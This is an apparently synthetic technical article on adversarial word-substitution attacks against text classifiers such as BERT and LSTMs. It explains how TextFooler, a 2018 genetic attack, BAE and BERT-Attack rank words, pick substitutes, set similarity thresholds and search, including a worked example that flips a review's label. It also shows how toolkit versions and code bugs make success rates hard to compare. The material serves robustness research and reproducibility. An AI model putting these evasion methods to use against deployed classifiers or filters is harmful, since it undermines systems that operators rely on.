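# Inconsistent attack settings and reproducibility in research on adversarial text

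## How a word-substitution attack works and what its score depends on

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples and give each label a confidence score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give it the original label. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change many pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. In text, a reader can see every altered word, so researchers looked for changes that ought to preserve the meaning, chiefly swapping words for synonyms. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model.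 The classifier labels a sentence about an actor's "perfect performance" positive with 99% confidence, but labels the same sentence negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaces "perfect".

Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers published dozens of automatic procedures for finding such swaps, usually reporting a percentage for each. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the procedure finds an allowed change that flips the classifier's prediction. It usually covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The definition of an allowed change differed between papers, so the percentages often do not measure the same thing.

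Two papers illustrate the problem. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) reported a success rate of 97% on IMDB film reviews and 70% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) then introduced an attack named TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. They reported success rates of 99.7% and 95.8% on the same two datasets and listed them beside the earlier figures as an improvement. TextFooler also changed fewer words, 5.1% on IMDB compared with 14.7% for the earlier attack.

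TextFooler and the older attack applied different limits to the changes they allowed. TextFooler's gain could therefore come from a better search or from looser limits, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. When they ran both searches under the same limits, the older one came out slightly ahead. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, also cite this comparison as one that ignores the difference in limits. Jin and colleagues say they compared the attacks on the same target model and dataset, yet their figures for the older attack match those in the 2018 paper, which came from networks that Alzantot and colleagues had trained themselves. Jin and colleagues seem to have carried the figures over rather than rerun the attack.

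### The four parts of an attack

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Both attacks assume black-box access, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can send it texts and read back the predicted label and confidence scores. Each text sent is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one input. An attacker with white-box access could see which words matter from the model's gradients, but a black-box attacker has to work this out from the results of queries.

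Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software toolkit, around the observation that one can take almost any such attack apart into four components.

The *goal function* determines from the victim model's output whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one requires a particular wrong label. The two are equivalent for a review that is either positive or negative, but not for SNLI, which has three labels. Alzantot and colleagues required "entailment" to turn into "contradiction" or the reverse, whereas TextFooler succeeds with any label other than the original. The 70% and the 95.8% therefore count different events.

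The *transformation* produces candidate texts. Both attacks replace single words with words that have similar word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. Other attacks take substitutes from a thesaurus, generate them with a language model, or misspell the word.

*Constraints* are tests that a changed text must pass to be allowed. The 2018 attack discards neighbours beyond a certain distance from the original word, then uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words. It may change at most 20% of the words in a review, or 25% in the entailment task. TextFooler has no limit on the share of words changed, but it requires a minimum closeness between the old and new words, the same part of speech, and a minimum similarity between the whole sentences.

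These tests are all automatic, and a changed text can pass all of them and still differ in meaning from the original. The term "valid example" is best kept for a changed text whose original label human readers still judge correct. Usage varies here too. Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example as one that changes the prediction and exceeds a similarity threshold, which doesn't require human judgement.

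The *search method* decides which candidates to try and in what order. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which starts from 60 altered copies of the text and scores each by how far it moves the victim model towards the wrong label. It then makes new copies by taking each word at random from one of two parent copies, and changes one more word in each. Copies with better scores are more likely to be chosen as parents. The algorithm stops after 20 generations without success. TextFooler uses a greedy search, which keeps one text, improves it one word at a time and never undoes a change.

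Transformation and constraints together fix the search space, which is what the search method has to work with. In the notation of Yoo and colleagues, lightly adapted, for an original text x and constraints C₁ to Cₘ, each of which returns true or false,

S(x) = { x′ : the transformation can produce x′ from x, and Cⱼ(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m }.

An attack succeeds on x if its search method finds some x′ in S(x) that satisfies the goal function.

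TextAttack packages published attacks as "attack recipes", with all four components and their settings fixed, so a user can run each with a single command. Its documentation currently lists 24 attacks. TextAttack's maintainers advise against comparing unmodified recipes, because their constraints differ and a higher success rate may only reflect a less restrictive search space.

### TextFooler on one film review

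Jin and colleagues list this one-sentence review among their successful attacks: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The victim model, an LSTM (a type of neural network that reads text word by word), correctly labels the review negative. The paper gives the text before and after the attack but no scores in between, so the numbers in this walk-through are hypothetical.

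TextFooler begins by finding out which words the victim model leans on. It deletes each of the twelve words in turn and queries the model with what remains. Write F_Y(X) for the score that the model gives the correct label Y on the review X, and X∖w for the review without the word w. The importance of w is then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w),

as long as the predicted label stays the same. Suppose the full review scores 0.90 for "negative" and the review without "totally" scores 0.65. The importance of "totally" is 0.25. If the deletion flips the label, the formula adds the rise in the score of the new label. Should "negative" drop to 0.40 without "contrived" while "positive" climbs from 0.10 to 0.60, then "contrived" gets 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 and goes to the top. This ordering is the word importance ranking.

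The attack then excludes stop words, which are common function words whose replacement would break the grammar. The stop list in the TextAttack recipe for TextFooler, which follows the original public code, includes "the", "in", "are" and "from". This leaves eight words of the review that the attack can change.

TextFooler starts with the most important word and fetches up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of counter-fitted embeddings. Ordinary word vectors put words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and antonyms do that as much as synonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". Such neighbours would be useless for attacking a sentiment classifier, because swapping a word for its opposite changes the correct label. Counter-fitting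 adjusts existing vectors by minimising the sum of three penalties. The first applies when known antonyms are too close together, the second when known synonyms are apart, and the third when words that started as neighbours move apart, to preserve what the vectors already encode. After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

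"Afford" is related in meaning, but it is a verb, so it cannot replace "expensive". TextFooler's next filter removes such candidates by keeping only those with the same part of speech as the original word.

The last filter compares whole sentences. TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the review and passes the text through the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector. The sentence-encoder similarity measures how close this vector is to the vector for the original text, and TextFooler discards any candidate that falls below the threshold. Jin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a review that compares a film to "melrose place". TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the filter and with "mise" when it did not.

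The attack then queries the victim model with the surviving candidates. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails on an input if the list runs out without a flip.

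The attack succeeded on the review above. It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the victim model's label switched to positive. The other five open words did not change, either because the label flipped before the attack reached them or because none of their candidates both passed the filters and lowered the score.

TextFooler changed three of twelve words, or 25%, excluding punctuation. The same text would have counted as a failure under the 20% cap that Alzantot and colleagues set for reviews.

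The TextFooler paper's definition of an adversarial example also differs slightly from its pseudocode. The definition compares the final text with the original, while the pseudocode compares each new candidate with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode, every swap can pass the similarity test even if the swaps together move the text further from the original than the threshold seems to permit. Whether a text belongs to the search space can also depend on the order in which the attack made the changes, which the formal definition of S(x) does not allow.

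### How large the search space is

Loosening a constraint or adding substitutes enlarges the search space. If the search is exhaustive, meaning that it tries every text in the space, this can never lower the attack's success rate. The larger space contains every text in the smaller one, so the search will still find any label-flipping text it found before. It may also find such texts for inputs on which the attack previously failed. An author can therefore raise the success rate without improving the search.

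A greedy search has no such guarantee. Suppose that the first word has one substitute, which lowers the correct label's score to 0.70, and that changing the second word then lowers it to 0.45 and flips the label. If a looser threshold gives the first word a second substitute that lowers the score to 0.60, the greedy search picks that one, changes the second word, reaches 0.55 and fails. The successful combination is still in the search space, but the search never tries it. Yoo and colleagues say more loosely that a search with more candidates is more likely to find one that fools the victim model. This is a reasonable expectation for practical searches, but it is not guaranteed.

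Practical attacks do not search exhaustively because the numbers forbid it. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, every position offers T + 1 choices, the substitutes plus the original word. That makes (T + 1)^W combinations, one of which is the unchanged text, so the number of changed texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

With three words and two substitutes each, this gives 3³ − 1 = 26 altered texts, of which six have one word changed, twelve have two and eight have all three. The film review has eight open words, so with 50 substitutes each the formula gives 51⁸ − 1, or about 46 trillion. TextFooler needs at most 413 queries for the same review, with one for the original, twelve for the deletions and up to 50 for each of the eight words. Jin and colleagues report an average of 126 queries on this dataset in attacks on the LSTM.

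From the same eight words, the 2018 attack can produce 480 texts. Its language-model filter allows four substitutes for each word, and its 20% cap permits two changes in a text of twelve words, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 texts with one change and 28 × 16 = 448 with two. TextFooler's 46 trillion is an upper limit, since its part-of-speech and sentence-encoder filters remove an unknown share. But even with just four substitutes per word, TextFooler could produce 5⁸ − 1 = 390,624 texts, because nothing limits the number of words it may change.

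### Settings that can move the score

A published percentage depends partly on the attack's settings and partly on the experiment's, such as the choice of metric. Besides the success rate, many papers report accuracy under attack, which is the share of all test inputs that the victim model still classifies correctly after the attack. TextFooler reduced the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3%. The table shows what the two papers did for each setting.

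| Setting | Alzantot and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution source | 8 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
| Thresholds and other limits | Word distance; best 4 by language model; share of words changed | Word similarity; part of speech; sentence-encoder similarity |
| Word ranking | None; random choice that favours words with many neighbours | By deletion |
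| Query budget | None stated; at most 20 generations of 60 texts | None stated; ends when the ranked words run out |
| Metric | Success rate | Accuracy before and after the attack; success rate in the comparison with earlier attacks |
| Test sample | 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs, all correctly classified | 1,000 randomly chosen test examples |
| Victim model (IMDB; SNLI) | LSTM; a network that sums word vectors | LSTM; InferSent, a sentence-encoding network |

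## Paper, original code and toolkit: which version of an attack was run

The TextFooler settings in the table above come from the paper. Researchers can rerun the attack with at least two programs, the code that Jin and colleagues released and the recipe in TextAttack. All three versions are called TextFooler but differ in several settings, so readers can't tell from a result labelled "TextFooler" which words the attack could substitute or how similar the new text had to be to the original.

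### TextFooler in three versions

The fullest record of the differences is the comments in TextAttack's source code, where the developers explain the values they chose. These comments are somewhat more credible because Di Jin, the first author of the TextFooler paper, also co-wrote the TextAttack paper.

One difference is the minimum cosine similarity that TextFooler requires between the old and new words. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two word vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Jin and colleagues give the minimum as 0.7. TextAttack's developers concluded from "analysis of the released code and some empirical results" that the real value is 0.5, and they set 0.5 in the recipe. At 0.5, a replacement can be up to 60 degrees from the original word, compared with about 46 degrees at 0.7. The difference has no effect on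 a word whose 50 nearest neighbours all score above 0.7, because the attack takes replacements only from those 50.

The recipe's part-of-speech filter is also looser than the paper's, because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Jin and colleagues list an error in which the attack replaced "biking" with "motorcycle", which they attribute to "biking" being both a noun and a verb. The recipe's filter would allow this swap even if the tagger had correctly labelled "biking" as a verb.

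The recipe and the released code share a stop list of words that TextFooler can't change. Besides function words, the list contains "empty", which can express a reviewer's judgment of a film.

### The missing π

The sentence check differs most between versions. Jin and colleagues write that the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors must exceed "a preset threshold". According to the comments in TextAttack's source, the released code uses the angle instead and makes a mistake in the conversion.

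Call the angle θ and measure it in radians, so that a right angle is π/2. The usual angular similarity is 1 − θ/π. Dividing by π puts the result on a scale from 0, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. TextFooler's code omits the division and computes 1 − θ. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts a candidate if

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which means θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or cos θ ≥ cos(0.5) ≈ 0.878.

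On the correct scale, the same limit is 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841. TextAttack's developers put this number in the recipe, so that a correct formula would accept the same candidates as the faulty one. Someone who instead copied the 0.5 from the code into a correct formula would get a very different filter:

1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5, which means θ ≤ π/2, or cos θ ≥ 0.

Any candidate with a non-negative cosine would pass. The table adds two further readings that a careful person could arrive at.

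| Rule | Largest angle allowed | Smallest cosine allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Released code: 1 − θ ≥ 0.5 | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| TextAttack recipe: 1 − θ/π ≥ 0.841 | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| 0.841 read as a cosine | 32.8° | 0.841 |
| 0.5 read as a cosine | 60° | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on the correct angular scale | 90° | 0 |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make. The overview of recipes in TextAttack's documentation lists TextFooler's sentence check as cosine similarity, but the recipe's source code uses angular similarity.

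The missing π makes the sentence check stricter than its nominal threshold, but the word threshold of 0.5 is looser than the 0.7 in the paper. The net effect on TextFooler's published success rates is unknown. Morris and colleagues saw the success rate fall by over 70 percentage points after tightening several constraints at once, so thresholds can matter a great deal, but they did not measure the effect of either deviation on its own.

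The recipe also compares less text than the paper suggests. It encodes a 15-word window around the changed word, before and after the swap, rather than the whole text. This matters for long inputs. One word is less than half a percent of a 215-word review, the average length on IMDB, so swapping it may barely change the sentence encoder's output. The same word makes up almost 7% of a 15-word window.

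The recipe skips the sentence check for texts shorter than the window. The review about "impossibly contrived situations" has twelve words, so the recipe would screen substitutes only with the word-vector threshold and the part-of-speech rule.

The word importance ranking also differs. The paper's method deletes each word, but a user pointed out on GitHub that the released code replaces it with an out-of-vocabulary marker. The reply, which gave no figures, was that tests of both methods had shown no obvious difference. TextAttack's recipe deletes the word, so it follows the paper on ranking but the released code on thresholds and stop words.

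### BERT-Attack and BAE in two toolkits

The choice of toolkit changes more for two later attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE. Both take their substitute words from BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. BAE, by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, hides the word under attack and collects BERT's suggestions for the gap. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the word visible because, they argue, BERT could otherwise fill the gap in "I like the ..." with "dog" as easily as with "cat", whichever word was there originally.

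BERT splits rare words into pieces called sub-words, which complicates substitution. If a word has t pieces and BERT generates K suggestions for each, there are K^t combinations. Li and colleagues use BERT to rank all of them by how natural they are, and keep the best K. For a three-piece word with K = 48, that means ranking 48³ = 110,592 combinations.

Both attacks are available in TextAttack and in OpenAttack, another open-source toolkit. The table gives the default settings in each toolkit's source code.

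| Setting | BERT-Attack, TextAttack | BERT-Attack, OpenAttack | BAE, TextAttack | BAE, OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 48 in July 2026; 8 in August 2026 | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| Sub-words | Combines suggestions for the pieces | Combines 4 suggestions per piece; keeps the first 24 combinations | Whole words only | Drops suggestions that are word fragments |
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.2; whole text | No filter | At least 0.936; 15-word window; no check on shorter texts | At least 0.936; whole text |
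| Cap on changed words | 40% | About 20% | None | About 20% |
| Stop words | Toolkit's default list | Toolkit's default list, also barred as substitutes | Toolkit's default list | Toolkit's default list, also barred as substitutes |

For BERT-Attack, the two toolkits differ in every row. OpenAttack severely limits the sub-word combinations it considers for long words. Three pieces with four suggestions each give 64 combinations, but the script cuts the list to 24 before ranking them. Because of the order in which it builds the list, those 24 include only the top two suggestions for the first piece. Users wouldn't learn this from OpenAttack's documentation, which describes the setting for the number of candidates as the number of "most important words / sub-words to substitute for".

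For sentiment classification, Li and colleagues describe a filter that uses a synonym resource to remove antonyms, because BERT readily suggests "bad" as a replacement for "good" when both fit the context. OpenAttack has a similar filter that is off by default, and TextAttack's recipe has none. A rerun with either default may therefore count some successes that the original method would have excluded, though how many is unknown.

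TextAttack's developers took several settings for BERT-Attack from correspondence with one of its authors. In the paper, Li and colleagues mention a sentence-similarity threshold without giving a value. The author explained that the value depended on the dataset and was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for ones like MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. The author also explained that the filter was applied after the attack had produced all its texts. TextAttack instead fixes the threshold at 0.2 for every dataset and applies it during the search, so the attack can look for another text when one is too dissimilar, rather than having that text counted as a failure.

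### What the BAE emails revealed

The comments on BAE in TextAttack's source code quote emails from one of the attack's authors, who wrote that BAE kept most of TextFooler's specifications to isolate the benefit of BERT's suggestions. These included the 15-word window and a similarity threshold of only 0.1 for texts shorter than the window, which the author described as "almost always accepting the new text". BAE's code also compared each new text with the version just before the latest change, not with the original. The comments also quote the BAE paper, which describes a threshold of 0.8 for the cosine similarity between the adversarial text and the input.

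TextAttack's recipe differs from BAE's code on the last of these points by comparing each text with the original, a change the author had suggested by email. It also drops the check on short texts instead of setting a threshold of 0.1. This is nearly equivalent, but if BAE's code computes 1 − θ, as TextFooler's does, a threshold of 0.1 still requires a cosine of at least 0.62.

TextAttack's developers reasoned that BAE's code had inherited the faulty formula, which omits π, so they converted the threshold of 0.8 into 1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936. That value is correct for an angular similarity, but the recipe applies it to a cosine. The recipe therefore allows angles up to 20.6 degrees, which matches neither the paper's limit of 36.9 degrees (a cosine of 0.8) nor the faulty formula's limit of 11.5 degrees (0.2 radians).

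OpenAttack's developers then took the 0.936 and its explanation from TextAttack. According to the notes in OpenAttack's source, its BAE script is adapted from the BERT-Attack code, "given the high similarity between the two attack methods". The notes' link for BAE's code leads to TextAttack's recipe. OpenAttack's BAE is therefore based on both BERT-Attack's code and TextAttack's reconstruction of BAE. It limits changed words to about 20%, as does OpenAttack's BERT-Attack, whereas TextAttack's BAE has no such limit.

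OpenAttack's BAE script has other peculiarities that its name would not lead anyone to expect:

- Garg and Ramakrishnan rank words by deleting them. The script leaves each word where it is and inserts a marker for an unknown word after it, so the score measures how much the insertion disturbs the victim model.
- To get substitutes for the fourth word, the script hides the fourth piece of the text. These are the same only if BERT has split none of the earlier words. If the third word has two pieces, BERT receives the text with the second half of the third word missing, and the script puts its suggestions in place of the fourth word.
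- TextAttack's BAE checks the part of speech of the replaced word and allows nouns and verbs to stand in for each other. OpenAttack's script tags the entire text again and rejects the substitute if any word's tag has changed.

The cap on changed words is approximate in both of OpenAttack's scripts. Before each new word, the scripts check whether the number of changes so far exceeds 20% of the text's length, rounded down. For a twelve-word text the limit is two, but the scripts stop only after exceeding it, so they can change a third word and alter 25% of the text. When no candidate for a word lowers the correct label's score, the scripts can also leave the last one they tried in the text without counting it.

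Reading the code reveals these differences. Nobody appears to have measured how any of them affects the success rate, and some may well be harmless.

### Other recipes that depart from their papers

Some departures are much plainer, and the documentation mentions a few. TextAttack's overview lists the recipe for the 2018 genetic attack as untargeted, but the paper's 70% on SNLI came from a targeted attack, so running the recipe on SNLI measures something different. Seq2Sick, an attack on translation models, was white-box in its paper, but the recipe is black-box.

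The comments in TextAttack's *TextBugger* recipe quote the paper directly above the code, so a reader who checked only the comments would miss that the code differs from the paper. TextBugger misspells words or replaces them with close neighbours. The quoted passage specifies the five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The line below it retrieves five neighbours with the same toolkit component as the TextFooler recipe, which uses counter-fitted vectors instead. The paper's method also replaces characters with ones that look similar or are adjacent on the keyboard, but the recipe includes only the first of these two kinds of replacement.

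Yoo and colleagues deliberately changed two search methods. The genetic algorithm mixes two parent texts (crossover), and particle swarm optimisation mixes each text with the best ones found so far. They note that the original programs do not check the constraints after this mixing. For example, if an attack may change at most two words, one parent could have changes in the first and second words and the other in the fifth and sixth. Both are within the limit, but their offspring can have four changes. Yoo and colleagues added a check after each crossover so that all the search methods in their benchmark had to stay in the same search space. They call the difference small, and it was necessary for their purpose, but their figures for the two methods do not measure how the original programs perform.

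### Reruns that missed the published figure

Researchers have documented few failed attempts to reproduce these attacks, and their accounts are short. In a footnote, Yoo and colleagues say they left out a 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each by a probability rule, "due to failure to replicate its results". They give no settings or figures for the attempt, so readers cannot tell from the footnote whether the original result was wrong, the description was incomplete or the new implementation was faulty.

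The other account, which includes figures, comes from a GitHub user who reported running TextFooler against BERT on AG News, a dataset of news items on four topics. The user had taken both the trained model and the 1,000 test texts from Jin and colleagues.

| | Paper | User's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| Words changed | 22.0% | 25.1% |
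| Queries per text | 357 | 481.7 |

The 11.5% accuracy under attack that the user quoted from the paper is its figure for short film reviews. The attack fooled BERT on about 87% of the correctly classified texts in the paper and about 69% in the rerun, where it also needed more changes and queries.

The identical accuracy before the attack suggests that the model and the texts were the same. Yoo and colleagues class TextFooler's type of search as deterministic, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The remaining possibilities are the attack program, its settings, or the files it loads, such as the word vectors and the sentence encoder. The user wrote that all the other attacks had come close to the paper's results, which makes a general fault in the installation less likely. Nobody in the thread established the cause, and a single user's report is weak evidence against a published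 figure.

On the same dataset, Li and colleagues report an accuracy under attack of 10.6% for BERT-Attack and 12.5% for TextFooler. That 1.9-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap between the two runs of TextFooler. All of their TextFooler figures for AG News are identical to those of Jin and colleagues, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. For the genetic attack, they point to TextAttack. Their comparison thus seems to combine a new program for BERT-Attack, published figures for TextFooler, and a toolkit's version of the genetic attack.

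### How toolkit versions change an attack

Even naming the toolkit doesn't identify which version of an attack was run, because recipes change. TextAttack's *Releases* page lists several corrections that affect measured results. Version 0.2.15 fixed a bug that made the component fetching BERT's suggestions pick the least probable words first. The BAE and BERT-Attack recipes both rely on that component. The same version changed the TextBugger recipe's default parameters and fixed an error that had made TextAttack report too few queries.

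In version 0.3.7, the developers updated the recipe for a faster variant of the genetic attack "to match paper", which implies that earlier results under that name came from an attack that differed from the paper's. They also made the greedy search with word ranking use fewer queries when the attack may not change some words. A newer version can therefore report a lower query count because the attack made fewer queries, but a lower count from before 0.2.15 can be a reporting error.

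In July 2026, TextAttack's recipe for BERT-Attack considered 48 candidates per word and carried a warning that the attack was "super slow". By August, the documentation gave the default as 8, "down from the paper's 48", to keep the running time manageable. This cuts the number of combinations for a word of three pieces from 110,592 to 512, and it shrinks the search space for every other word too. The documentation tells users who want to stay closer to the paper to raise the number again, but the recipe's name has not changed. Morris and colleagues still class the toolkit as "alpha", and its current release, 0.3.11, dates from August 2026.

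### Checks before comparing two attacks

Reading the source code of the installed version is the quickest check and is safer than relying on the documentation or comments. The items to look up are those in the table for BERT-Attack and BAE, plus the ranking method, the part-of-speech rule, and whether the sentence check uses the original text or the previous version of the text.

Readers need the formula to interpret a similarity threshold. Testing a program on two vectors at right angles shows which formula it uses. Cosine similarity gives 0, correct angular similarity gives 0.5, and TextFooler's faulty version gives 1 − π/2, or about −0.57. Running the attack on a text of fewer than 15 words shows whether the program applies the sentence check to short texts.

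The next step is to rerun the published experiment on the original model and texts before trying anything new. The first figure to compare is accuracy before the attack. If it differs from the published figure, the model or the data differ, and there is no point in examining the attack yet. If it matches but the other figures do not, as in the AG News case, the problem is probably in the attack program or its files. The share of words changed and the number of queries help distinguish versions of an attack, because two versions can produce similar accuracy under attack while differing on these measures.

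Finally, a short separate script can check whether the successful texts obey the attack's limits. It should compare each text with the original, recount the changed words and recompute the similarity. This would catch offspring that exceed a cap after crossover and changes that a counter missed. A counter placed around the victim model can check the number of queries, since it records every text the model receives, independently of the toolkit's own count.

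## Similarity thresholds and how they change the success rate

Two runs of the same attack program can give very different success rates if their similarity thresholds differ. Jin and colleagues explain only that their word threshold and number of neighbours balanced the diversity of substitutes against their similarity. Alzantot and colleagues state their values without a reason. Neither paper describes a test of which thresholds match readers' judgments of similarity.

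### Thresholds in the main attacks

The table gives the word thresholds as cosines, so a higher number always means a stricter limit. USE stands for Universal Sentence Encoder. The last row is a strict version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built to match human judgement.

| Attack | Smallest word cosine | Smallest sentence similarity | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 in the code; 0.7 in the paper | USE, cosine of about 0.878 in effect | Part of speech |
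| Genetic attack, 2018 | 0.75 or 0.875, depending on how one reads "0.5" | None | Language model; 20% or 25% of words |
| Faster genetic attack, 2019 | 0.75 in TextAttack | None | Language model; 20% of words |
| Improved genetic attack, 2019 | 0.75 per replacement in TextAttack | None | 20% of words |
| TextBugger | None | USE, cosine of 0.8 | Five neighbours per word |
| BAE | None | USE, cosine of 0.8 in the paper; 0.936 in TextAttack | Part of speech |
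| BERT-Attack | None | 0 to 0.7 by dataset, according to an author; 0.2 in TextAttack | 40% of words in TextAttack |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | BERT sentence encoder, cosine of 0.98 | Part of speech; grammar checker |

The genetic attacks limit each word substitution but don't compare whole texts. BAE and BERT-Attack have no such word-level limit, so they rely mostly on a sentence check to preserve the meaning. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, an overview of the toolkit's attacks, also lists a sentence check as TextBugger's only constraint.

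Ranking attacks by their nominal thresholds can put them in the wrong order of strictness. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives TextBugger's sentence threshold as 0.8 and describes the 0.5 in TextFooler and BAE as lower. But because TextFooler's code is missing a π, its 0.5 is equivalent to a cosine of 0.878, which is stricter than TextBugger's 0.8. The 0.5 for BAE also conflicts with the 0.8 that TextAttack's developers quote from the BAE paper.

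Attacks also differ in which encoder they use. According to TextAttack's project page, its recipe for a 2017 attack by Kuleshov uses an older sentence encoder based on "thought vectors", while a later attack called A2T uses DistilBERT. Each encoder spreads its similarity scores differently, so the same threshold is stricter with some encoders than with others.

Fluency checks have thresholds too. TextAttack's recipe for the faster genetic attack allows the new word's log-probability under a language model to differ from the old word's by up to 5.0. Morris allowed a drop of up to 2.0, measured with a different language model. If the logarithms are natural, the new word can be about 148 times less likely than the old one under a limit of 5.0, but only about 7 times less likely under a limit of 2.0.

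### Is 0.5 a distance or a squared distance?

The genetic attack has two possible values in the table because its authors set a maximum distance between word vectors, while TextFooler's authors set a minimum cosine. For vectors of length 1, one can convert between the two exactly. Morris and colleagues give the derivation. If u and v are the vectors of the old and new words and θ is the angle between them, then

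‖u − v‖² = (u − v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − 2u·v + ‖v‖² = 2 − 2cos θ,

because both lengths are 1 and u·v = cos θ. Rearranging gives

cos θ = 1 − ‖u − v‖²/2.

A limit of 0.5 on the squared distance requires a cosine of at least 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If 0.5 is the limit on the distance itself, the squared distance can be at most 0.25, and the cosine must be at least 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

| Word limit | Largest squared distance | Largest distance | Smallest cosine | Largest angle |
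|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 60.0° |
| TextFooler, paper | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 45.6° |
| Genetic attack, 0.5 as squared distance | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 41.4° |
| Genetic attack, 0.5 as distance | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 29.0° |
| TFAdjusted | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 25.8° |

Alzantot and colleagues describe their limit as a Euclidean distance, which would correspond to a similarity threshold of 0.875, close to the strictest row. A comment in TextAttack's recipe also calls it a Euclidean distance, but the line of code below it applies 0.5 to the "mse" distance. Morris and colleagues explain that this means the squared distance, and they give the genetic attack's similarity threshold as 0.75. The paper and the toolkit seem to differ on how far a substitute may be from the original word, and only the original program can show which value produced the published 97%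 success rate on IMDB.

The practical effect depends on how many of a word's eight nearest neighbours fall between the two limits. The limit also affects which words the genetic attack tries to change, because the attack favours words with many neighbours within that distance.

Converting between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance works only for vectors of equal, known length. Two vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 2 have a cosine of 1 and a distance of 1. Counter-fitted vectors usually have length 1, but anyone who loads a different set should check the lengths before converting a published limit.

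Even a correctly converted limit may not apply to the final text. TextAttack's recipe for the improved genetic attack allows up to five replacements of the word in one position, and it compares each new word with the one it replaces, not with the original. The minimum cosine similarity of 0.75 allows each replacement to move up to 41.4 degrees. Two replacements in the same direction can therefore put the word 82.8 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.125. As a result, the limit hardly restricts the distance between the original word and the one that readers see.

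### Asking readers where the threshold should be

To test whether existing thresholds preserve meaning, Morris and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the original and changed texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of at least 4 ("agree") as the standard for preserved meaning.

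Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, so both missed the standard. The genetic attack scored lower despite its tighter word threshold, and they suspect that TextFooler benefited from its sentence check. The genetic attack may also have scored lower because it changed more words. On IMDB, it changed 14.7% of the words in its own paper's experiment, while TextFooler changed 6.1% when it attacked BERT. The two sets of examples also came from different victim models, an LSTM for the genetic attack and BERT for TextFooler, so the gap of 0.58 does not isolate the effect of any one setting.

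On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a text. Morris and colleagues accepted only workers with a long record of approved work. They did not include easy questions with known answers to catch careless workers, but they recommend doing so in future surveys.

Morris and colleagues then used further surveys to find better thresholds, starting with single words. Workers rated whether replacing one word in a pair with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02, compared the groups' average ratings and chose 0.9 as the minimum similarity.

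With the word threshold fixed at 0.9, they generated attacks at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Workers rated 100 examples from each, again with ten ratings per example. At 0.98 the average worker agreed that the meaning was the same, so they chose it as the sentence threshold. This threshold applies to the cosine between sentence vectors from a BERT encoder already trained to score how similar two sentences are in meaning.

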